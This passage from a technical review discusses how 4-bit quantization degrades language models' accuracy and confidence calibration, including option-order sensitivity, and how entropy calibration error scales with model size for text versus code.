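Developers often store a model's parameters with less precision, called quantization, so that it fits on a phone or laptop. With 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, the model takes up about a quarter of the memory. Yang and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 27 percentage points. The average number of different answers in five samples rose from 3.8 to 4.2 for Qwen and from 3.0 to 3.5 for Gemma, and the most common answer more often received at most two of the five votes. The researchers ran each setting only once and call this a consistent association, not an established mechanism.

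*Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the chosen option was 0.68 at both levels of precision, but at 4 bits accuracy fell from 49% to 35% and ECE rose from 0.182 to 0.332. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ECE rose only from 0.240 to 0.284. Averaging over four orders of the options lowered the smaller 4-bit model's ECE from 0.332 to 0.087 and raised its accuracy to 48%. Much of the harm in that model therefore seems to involve sensitivity to the position of the options, which a developer can reduce by running three extra passes per question.

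Compression has a milder effect on most larger models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in confidence in most cases, but reductions of 10 to 13% for two 7-billion-parameter models on a few tests. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that 4-bit compression lowered confidence in the correct option and raised calibration error, most of all where the model was already uncertain. Recalibration could repair some of this, but it has to use answers from the compressed model because compression changes the distribution of the confidence scores (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026).

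Compression can make weak signals worse, but signals can be weak without it. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was already overconfident at 16 bits, and voting spoiled the largest share of answers, 10.5%, in a 16-bit model. Shen and Cacioli used compressed versions throughout, so their results can't show how much of the weakness existed before compression.

### Entropy calibration by size

If a model's uncertainty became more realistic simply because the model was larger, one might expect to see this in ordinary text as well. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied this in four families of base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the average entropy per token in text that a model writes with its average log loss per token on human text, which measures how surprising the model finds that text. In a calibrated model, the two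 are equal:

entropy calibration error = | entropy of the model's own text − log loss on human text |

The base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as they generated more text. The proposed reason is that a model occasionally picks a token that was rare in its training data, and then has to continue from unfamiliar text.

Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to the model's size raised to an exponent. For encyclopedia text and stories the exponent was about −0.05 on average, and for computer code about −0.3. At these rates, a model 140 times as large would have a calibration error only about 22% lower on text, but 77% lower on code. The researchers explain the difference by how common rare tokens are. In a simplified model where the frequency of a token falls with its rank to the power α, the predicted exponent is

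1/α − 1

Code has an α of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is near zero and a larger model keeps encountering new rare tokens. The fit is good, but the explanation is still tentative because it rests on only three datasets.

These measurements do not show whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The error they measured is also the opposite of the overconfidence seen in small chat models. Instruction tuning lowered entropy in the models that had tuned versions, so much that the largest ended up with too little. The results suggest that the benefit of a larger model depends on the material. Similar experiments on right and wrong answers would need to vary model size within one family and keep the training method and precision fixed.
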